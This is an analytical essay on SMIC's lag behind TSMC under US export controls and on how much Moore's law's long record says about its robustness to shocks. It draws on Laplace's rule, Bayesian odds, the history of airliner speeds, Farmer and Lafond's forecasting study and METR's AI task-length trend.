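Stacking seems to help the finished phone. IT之家 reports that the brokerage Bernstein thinks the Kirin 9050 Pro is about three years behind Apple's chips, compared with about four years for the previous generation. Bernstein also warns that heat and yield remain problems for large-scale production. If 70 percent of each kind of die worked and SMIC joined them without testing, only 49 percent of the pairs would work. Testing the dies first avoids most of that waste, but joining them can still ruin good ones.

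### AI chips and memory

Huawei says it has shipped more than 100 million devices with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026). A 300-millimetre wafer holds roughly 450 chips the size of the Kirin 9030. If half of them worked, making 100 million chips would take about 12,000 wafers a month for three years, or a little over a third of the output of an average advanced logic fab.

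AI processors compete for the same production lines. SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that makes 7 nm-class logic in volume, and both Huawei's Ascend processors and those of its rival Cambricon depend on it. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) treats this shortage of manufacturing capacity as a more immediate limit than the ability to design chips. Demand is still growing. In June, 60 Chinese technology executives told Bloomberg Intelligence that they would spend 46 percent of their AI processor budgets on local chips over the next year, up from 30 percent.

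Foreign fabs made some of these Chinese-designed chips. In 2024 a teardown of a Huawei Ascend processor found dies made by TSMC. Huawei had obtained them through another company. Samsung made chips for Kunlun, the AI chip unit of the Chinese search company Baidu, and the Financial Times named Kunlun among the customers in connection with the November rule. Counting every Chinese-designed AI chip as Chinese-made therefore overstates what SMIC has achieved.

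China's progress in memory chips has been uneven. The teardown found DRAM from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), packaged in late 2025, in some Kirin 9030 phones. Its density matched a generation that the leading makers introduced around 2019 or 2020, so CXMT is five or six years behind. Huawei used Samsung memory one generation newer in other phones of the same series. In flash memory, Yangtze Memory (YMTC) kept up with the leading makers, at least at first. It was selling chips with 232 layers of cells in 2022, about as early as any company in the world. Flash gains capacity mainly by stacking more layers, which depends less on the lithography equipment that China cannot buy. The United States put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022.

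### Chinese lithography machines and the money behind them

Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, has begun making immersion machines, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). It expects to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC and CXMT. The machines still need testing and are far behind ASML's.

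ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) contrasts this news with a June forecast by the AI Futures Project, a research group, that China would make such machines at commercial scale only in the mid-2030s. Five machines are too few to refute that forecast, since ASML sells more than 100 immersion machines a year. SMEE, an older Chinese maker whose staff have joined Aishengna, has also been promising a machine for 28 nm chips for about ten years.

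Chinese EUV lithography is further off. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Chinese engineers finished a prototype in early 2025, using some components from older ASML systems. According to TrendForce, the prototype generates EUV light but had not produced a working chip by December 2025. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

In October 2026 a startup, Langdao Silex, showed a separate EUV light source and claimed that it produces more than 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that the company did not switch it on and seems to measure the light where the plasma forms, before the mirrors absorb part of it. ASML's supplier delivered about 11 watts in working machines in 2012 and needed roughly six more years to reach the 250 watts that made EUV practical. At that pace Langdao would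 have a usable source in the early 2030s, but not the optics or the rest of the machine.

Jo (2026) interviewed two Korean materials scientists for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, and both suggested political reasons for publicising prototypes so early. Ahn Jin-ho thinks China wants to persuade the Americans that the controls are pointless, and Kim Hyung-joon thinks state-backed projects need results to show their funders. Experts in the article doubt that China can build a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years. Korean views may be biased because South Korean chipmakers compete with Chinese ones, but ASML was also slow to develop its own machine, which supports the doubt.

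The state funds these efforts largely through equity. China's main chip fund, known as the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, according to official figures. That is nearly $100 billion over ten years, on top of tax relief and local support. Aishengna has registered capital of 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion, from state-controlled shareholders. By comparison, TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026 alone. The first Big Fund came five years before the Huawei listing, so China was already trying to reduce its dependence on foreign chips when the controls began.

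### The lag in years

The simplest measure of the lag is the time between TSMC's volume production of a process and SMIC's production of a comparable one. The first two SMIC dates below come from the company, the next two from phones that analysts took apart, and the last is a projection.

| SMIC process | When it appeared | Nearest TSMC process | TSMC volume production | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
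| 28 nm | 2015 | 28 nm | 2011 | about 4 years |
| 14 nm | late 2019 | 16 nm | 2015 | a little over 4 years |
| N+2 | August 2023 | N7 | 2018 | about 5 years |
| N+3 | late 2025 | N6 | 2020 | about 5 years |
| N+4 | early 2028 or later | N5 | 2020 | nearly 8 years or more |

The lag widened by about a year after the controls began and then held steady. The comparison with N6 understates SMIC's lag, because TSMC was already making the much denser N5 in 2020. The last row assumes that N+4 follows N+3 after the same 27-month interval. STEEL Team and colleagues estimate that N+4 could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the density of N5, but expect it to be harder and slower than the step before it. More layers would need the fourfold patterning that SMIC now uses only for the tightest ones.

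In late 2019 TSMC's best chips were about three times as dense as SMIC's. TSMC's best process was about 2.2 times as dense as SMIC's in 2023 and again at the end of 2025. These later ratios use estimates of about 205 million transistors per square millimetre for N3E and 245 million for N2. The estimates are derived from the 460 million for AMD's stacked dies, assuming that N2 is 20 percent denser than N3E and N3P is 4 percent denser than N3E.

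The ratio held because TSMC has slowed down, so SMIC could stay about as far behind without making fast progress. SMIC's N+3 process came 27 months after N+2 and was 22 percent denser, a pace that would double density in nearly eight years. TSMC's plans imply a doubling in about nine years. In the Soviet era, when density doubled every two years, the same five-year lag meant a ratio of about 5.7.

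### Stuck, or pushed forward

One interpretation is that the controls work. Every SMIC process since 2021 belongs to the 7 nm class, each improvement has cost more than the last, and SMIC cannot make enough of the chips that China wants most. If it had kept its earlier lag of just over four years, it would have had 5 nm chips in 2024 and 3 nm chips around now. According to the projection in the table, its 5 nm chips will be at least three years late.

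That calculation assumes SMIC would have kept up if ASML had delivered its machine. Most chipmakers did not keep up. GlobalFoundries gave up at 7 nm and Intel lost years at 10 nm, although both had full access to foreign tools. SMIC might have fallen behind anyway, so the controls probably account for most of the extra delay, but perhaps not all of it.

The other reading is that the controls gave Chinese suppliers the customers they had lacked. Global Times' *GT Voice: US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* (2026) describes a virtuous cycle in which AI demand pays for research that improves domestic chips. Global Times is state media and has reason to play down the damage, but Moore described the same mechanism. Before 2020, TSMC made Huawei's best chips, and SMIC was unlikely to win those orders. Now Huawei must help SMIC improve, and toolmakers whose machines fabs once ignored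 have buyers. At the government's direction, SMIC is also licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the group that includes Hua Hong, which would spread the knowledge beyond one company.

SMIC's sales and research spending are still small. It spent $258 million on research in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $1 billion, which is less than a third of what ASML alone spends. Its record sales of $3.19 billion that quarter were about a fifteenth of TSMC's (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Even a profitable SMIC will struggle to pay for each new generation of chipmaking technology without state funding.

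Both readings can be right, because losing access to machines slowed SMIC within a few years, while a new toolmaking industry needs ten or more to catch up. The outcome depends on whether Chinese immersion and EUV machines work in volume production before repeated patterning becomes too expensive. On present evidence they will not, and the lag will grow until the early 2030s, though a working Chinese EUV machine by 2030 would change that.

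### Effects outside China

The controls did not visibly slow the leading edge. TSMC brought N3 into volume production at the end of 2022, weeks after the October rules, and N2 three years later. TSMC lost Huawei's orders, but other customers filled the capacity.

The controls could still affect the rest of the industry by reducing its suppliers' income. China accounted for roughly 16 percent of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026, and those sales help pay for the machines that TSMC, Samsung and Intel will need next. A complete ban would remove that income and give Chinese fabs more reason to buy from Aishengna. The controls could also affect the industry by provoking Chinese retaliation. In 2025 the United States gave up its broader software curbs in return for rare earths, which are used in the magnets and motors of chipmaking machines worldwide.

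## What a long unbroken record can prove

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on technology and statistics, grants that the trend has lasted more than 60 years and has even sped up at times, which suggests that it is hard to slow. But he considers those years unusually favourable. The main chipmaking countries avoided major war, and the American government subsidised research because it saw computing as an advantage over the Soviet Union. During that time, anyone who wanted to hold the trend back had only ordinary commercial means. He also points out that nobody has tried to slow chipmaking everywhere, as the export controls on China target one country.

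Branwen would see evidence of robustness if Moore's law had survived a nuclear war between several countries, or a legal campaign like the one against file-sharing. American courts shut down Napster, the first big file-sharing service, in 2001, and its users moved to other networks. No government has forbidden its own chipmakers to build better chips, so nobody knows whether they would get around a ban in a similar way.

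To show that governments can end a successful technology, he cites Ming China, which stopped Zheng He's sea voyages in the fifteenth century, and Tokugawa Japan, which suppressed firearms. Neither case is much like chipmaking. The Chinese court was the only customer for the voyages and could end them by no longer paying for them. Japan's rulers had no foreign enemy nearby that would keep improving guns. A government that halted its own chip industry today would leave the market to rivals, so a halt would need agreement among all the main chipmaking countries.

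Branwen's point about subsidies applies best to the 1960s, since American chipmakers sold mostly to private customers after that. His point about war is stronger, because it holds for the whole period.

### Counting good years

Someone who knew only that the trend had lasted 60 years could still estimate its chances. Suppose that in every year the trend has the same unknown probability p of continuing. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect if every value of p between 0 and 1 seems equally likely at the start. After n good years and no bad ones, the probability of k more good years is

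(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

The formula comes from averaging over p. The chance of n good years in a row is pⁿ, which averages 1/(n + 1) over all values of p, and the chance of n + k in a row averages 1/(n + k + 1). Dividing the second average by the first gives the chance of k more good years after the first n.

A 60-year record gives Moore's law a 61/71, or 86 percent, chance of holding for ten more years. The chance is 98 percent for one more year and about 50 percent for another 60. Counting in doublings instead of years makes little difference, since 30 doublings in 60 years give a 31/36 chance of five more, also 86 percent.

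Applying the rule requires a definition of a good year, and the record looks unbroken for transistors per package but not for density. A bigger problem is that the rule assumes all years are alike. Laplace applied it to the sunrise and added that anyone who understood why the sun rises could be far more confident than the count of past mornings would justify. With chips, understanding the causes should make people less confident, because several of the conditions that supported the record could change.

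The weakness becomes obvious if one counts severe shocks instead of years. If the leading chipmakers have never been through a war on their own territory, then n is zero, and Laplace's rule puts their chance of surviving one at 1/2, the figure it gives when there is no evidence at all.

### What surviving a shock would add

One opinion is that Moore's law is robust and would probably continue through a severe shock. Another is that it has been lucky and a severe shock would probably have broken it. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds of the first opinion against the second are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the first is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

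The two opinions lead to the same expectations in calm years. If the chance of a good year is 98 percent under both, the chance of 60 good years in a row is about 30 percent under both. Because these chances are equal, the 60 years don't change the odds between the two opinions, and another hundred calm years wouldn't either.

Suppose that a severe shock would break the trend with probability 0.2 if the trend is robust and 0.8 if it has only been lucky. The trend would then survive with probability 0.8 or 0.2, so surviving the shock multiplies the odds that it is robust by four.

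| Severe shocks survived | Odds of "robust" against "lucky" | Chance of surviving the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 68% |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 79% |

The last column cannot exceed 80 percent, because on these numbers even a robust trend has a one in five chance of breaking in a severe shock. The probabilities are invented, and the shifts would be smaller if the two opinions were closer together.

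Chipmakers have survived many smaller shocks, including the 1999 earthquake and this year's helium shortage, but these are weak evidence that the trend is robust, because even someone who thinks it has been lucky would have expected it to survive a week without power. If someone who thinks the trend is robust gives it a 99 percent chance of surviving each such shock, and someone who thinks it has been lucky gives it 95 percent, ten survivals in a row move even odds only to about three to two in favor of robustness. Kurzweil and Jurvetson's chart spans bigger shocks, but computing had almost no trend for the Depression to break, and the fastest progress of the 1940s took place in a country that bombers did not reach.

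A trend can also be robust against one kind of shock and fragile against another. The industry's workarounds during the long delay of EUV show how engineers cope when a machine comes late, but they are almost no evidence of what would happen if the engineers could not get to work.

Over the next ten years, the trend's chance of survival depends about as much on how likely a severe shock is as on whether the trend is robust or lucky. Suppose the trend has an 86 percent chance of getting through ten calm years, the figure from Laplace's rule, and there is a 20 percent chance of a severe shock in that time. A robust trend would then have about an 83 percent chance of surviving and a lucky one about 72 percent. If a severe shock were certain, the chances would be 69 and 17 percent.

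### Changing history to see whether the trend breaks

Nobody can rerun the twentieth century with an added war, but some people use imagined histories to test models that predict an outcome from past events. They imagine a different but realistic past, then try to change the outcome without changing the model's inputs, or the inputs without changing the outcome. If either is easy, the model is missing something important.

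For example, suppose someone claims that once Martin Luther published his theses in 1517, Europe was bound to dominate the world four centuries later. A plague that emptied Europe in 1600 would have prevented this, even though the theses had been published. If the person replies that they obviously meant "barring a plague", they would have to list the conditions their claim depends on, which would improve it.

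The economist Robin Hanson has proposed predicting when the next leap in economic growth will come from the gaps between past leaps, such as the beginnings of farming and industry. His model does badly on the test, because a colder climate or a lack of plants worth growing could have delayed farming by thousands of years. That would have changed the forecast without changing anything about the technology behind the next leap.

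Moore's law looks much more robust than Hanson's model on this test. If Intel had gone bankrupt early, or if some popular use of computers had never caught on, other firms might well have continued the doubling, as they did when firms actually dropped out.

The comparison is too kind to Moore's law, however, because it tests farming against a changed climate but chipmaking only against the loss of one company. An asteroid that killed half of humanity in 1985 would have ended the doubling too. A defender can answer that each model should be tested only against the kinds of events in its own history. A theory of all human history has to cope with ice ages and plagues, while Moore's law covers a few decades in market economies, so slumps and changes of government would be fair tests. But that answer also excuses Moore's law from a war among chipmakers because none has happened, and Branwen's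 complaint is that the record includes no such war.

People may also struggle to think of something that would stop Moore's law because they do not know what drives it. The industry's history suggests better candidates than Intel's bankruptcy. Without the Minuteman and Apollo chip orders, the trend would probably have started years later, and a long blockade of Taiwan today would cut off the supply of chips made on the newest node.

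In The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, Kelly imagines that communism won the Cold War and that chips developed in a Soviet-style world. He guesses that progress would have been slower but would still have come. The real Soviet record cannot test this guess, because the Soviets copied American chips, which would not have existed in Kelly's imagined world.

Kelly believes the trend comes mostly from the technology, because small circuits are better in almost every way and because such curves often begin before anyone notices them. Magnetic storage was improving exponentially from 1956, about 50 years before anyone named the pattern after Kryder. But he accepts that money and law can change the pace. IBM aimed to improve the density of its disks by about 25 percent a year, then raised its target to 60 percent after smaller competitors improved faster than that. The cost of sending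 data halved every 79 months until the United States deregulated telecommunications around 1993, then every 12 months. If chip progress slowed by the same factor, the doubling time would be 13 years instead of two. Kelly could still call that Moore's law, but a company that had planned its products around the two-year pace would consider the law to have failed.

### Trends that people remember

Moore's law became famous because it lasted, so the length of its record is partly a result of how people choose which trends to discuss. If 1,000 technologies all began to improve at a steady rate, and each trend had a 10 percent chance of ending in any year, about two would still be running after 60 years. People would write books to explain why those two had lasted, although each would still have a 10 percent chance of ending the next year.

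That example assumes that all the trends are equally fragile. If half of them have only a 1 percent chance of ending each year, about 274 of those will last 60 years, along with about one of the fragile ones, so nearly every survivor is durable. A long record is therefore evidence against weaknesses that would have shown up in ordinary years, but not against a weakness that only a war would expose, because a trend with that weakness would also have survived 60 years without a war.

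Choosing what to measure has a similar effect. Digital camera makers raised pixel counts exponentially until buyers decided they had enough pixels and began to care about speed and low-light performance. Kelly expects the same to happen to transistor counts, with people plotting something else whenever one curve flattens, so that Moore's law, "redefined", will never end. Its survival would then prove little, as with the earlier revisions that Mollick traced.

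People also remember the failed predictions that Moore's law would end. By Kelly's account, IBM scientists predicted in 1978, and again in 1988, that the law had ten years left, and Moore himself expected it to stop at 250 nanometres, which the industry passed in 1997. These mistakes are good evidence that experts underestimate what engineers can do about technical limits, but they are much weaker evidence about political shocks, which the forecasts did not concern. The industry analyst Len Jelinek came closer in 2009, when he said that the law would cease to drive chip manufacturing after 2014, the year in which Flamm dates the end of the two-year cycle.

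### When airliners stopped getting faster

Long-distance travel had a comparable record until the middle of the twentieth century. IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* puts the speed of large ocean liners at about 35 kilometres an hour in 1900 and the speed of the Boeing 707 at 885 kilometres an hour in 1958. Speed therefore rose by an average of 5.6 percent a year, doubling about every 13 years. Travellers moved from steamships to propeller aircraft and then to jets, much as computing moved from relays to vacuum tubes and then to transistors.

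Airliners have flown at about the same speed ever since. At the old rate, passengers would have reached the speed of an orbiting satellite in the early 2020s. In 1958 Laplace's rule would have given the trend a 59/69 (86 percent) chance of lasting ten more years, the same as for Moore's law today. The trend's end does not refute that forecast, which allowed a one-in-seven chance of failure. Progress between 1900 and 1958 was also less regular than the average suggests. Still, the trend ended despite nearly six decades of growth and two changes of technology.

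Airliners stopped getting faster in the 1960s, but not because of a war or slump. In MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn't commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* (2009), the aeronautics professor Mark Drela mainly blames fuel economy. Modern engines send most of their air around the turbine instead of through it, which saves fuel but works best at somewhat lower speeds. A slower aircraft can also have less sharply swept wings, which makes it lighter and cheaper. Airliners in 2009 cruised at 480 to 510 knots, compared with 525 for the 707.

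Governments both helped and hindered faster flight. Britain and France agreed by treaty to build the Concorde, which carried passengers at just over twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But aircraft flying faster than sound produce a loud boom on the ground, so many countries banned supersonic flights over their land. That left the Concorde with a small market for expensive flights, mostly across the Atlantic. Engineers had shown that faster airliners were possible, but too few passengers would pay to fly on them.

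The closest parallel in chips is the clock rate. When it stalled, chipmakers added cores, much as aircraft makers went on to improve fuel use. Transistor counts could also stall if customers stopped paying for the next node, even with every fab intact. Customers for AI chips are not close to doing that in 2026.

Extrapolation did better for spacecraft. In 1953 the US Air Force plotted the speed of the fastest aircraft year by year and extended the line, which reached orbital speed within four years. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. The same sort of curve would have been badly wrong for airliners, so a forecaster also has to correctly choose what the curve applies to.

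### Forecasts tested on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how well such trends usually hold. They collected cost histories for 66 technologies, from chemicals and beer to solar panels and DRAM, and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. For the other 53, they took each past year in turn, estimated the rate of progress from the previous five years, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They then compared more than 6,000 forecasts with the actual costs.

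In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. A bad year therefore leaves the technology permanently behind its old line. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock and m the number of past changes used to estimate the rate, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is about

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

In the model, forecast error has two terms. The first comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the second from errors in estimating the rate, which matter more the further ahead one looks. Actual errors were larger than the model predicted, but matched it once Farmer and Lafond allowed each year's shock to carry over partly into the next.

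Their transistor series covers 38 years, in which the cost fell by about 39 percent a year. Their model's best forecast for the following ten years is a 148-fold fall, with a 95 percent range from roughly 15-fold to 1,500-fold. Mack estimated that the cost fell by 17 or 18 percent a year in the decade to 2015, or about sevenfold overall. By a rough calculation, the chance of so small a fall under the model would have been less than 1 percent. The comparison is loose because Mack estimated manufacturing costs, while the series may follow prices. Even so, the slowdown looks like a real change in the rate of decline, which the model does not allow for.

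Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but argue that breaks are too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. Their results support this on average. Over horizons of more than 11 years, though, they found some evidence that progress was slower than forecast, as one would expect if trends tend to fade. Trend lines can still be more accurate than alternatives such as expert forecasts, which for several decades underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by about a factor of three.

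The choice of technologies probably makes trends look more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond took the series they could find and kept only those that passed a test for falling costs over their full length. A technology that improved for ten years and then stalled could fail that test, which would exclude its bad forecasts from the results. Their results held when they removed half the technologies at random, but that check cannot correct for failures that were already missing. Many of the series also cover only 15 or 20 years, so few are likely to include a severe shock.

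Transistor costs fell more steadily than those of most fast-moving technologies in the sample. Costs that fall faster usually fall more erratically. For a technology whose costs fall as fast as the transistor's, the fitted relationship gives a typical yearly shock of about 0.40 on the logarithmic scale, but the transistor's was 0.24. This steadiness could come from something durable in the technology or from steady demand and investment, and the cost series alone is not enough to tell which.

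Comparing forecasts based on time with forecasts based on output does not help much either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two methods usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, which is unsurprising because output usually rises over time. The forecasts would diverge only if output stopped growing at its usual rate, as it might in a war or a long slump.

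Some people who forecast the progress of AI cite Moore's law as a reason to trust a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The best-known such line comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. It shows that the length of task AI agents complete half the time, measured in human working time, had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR has since measured a faster pace. Sceptics reply that chip research grew slowly enough for companies to keep paying for it, at about 7 percent a year by Bloom and colleagues' main estimate, while spending on AI has risen far more abruptly. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue that task length must grow in proportion to the computing power that developers use, since both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Using OpenAI's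 own projections of its computing power, they estimate that AI will reach month-long tasks at 80 percent reliability seven years later than the straight line implies. Their model excludes the possibility that AI speeds up its own development without more computing power, and they describe their experimental evidence as limited.
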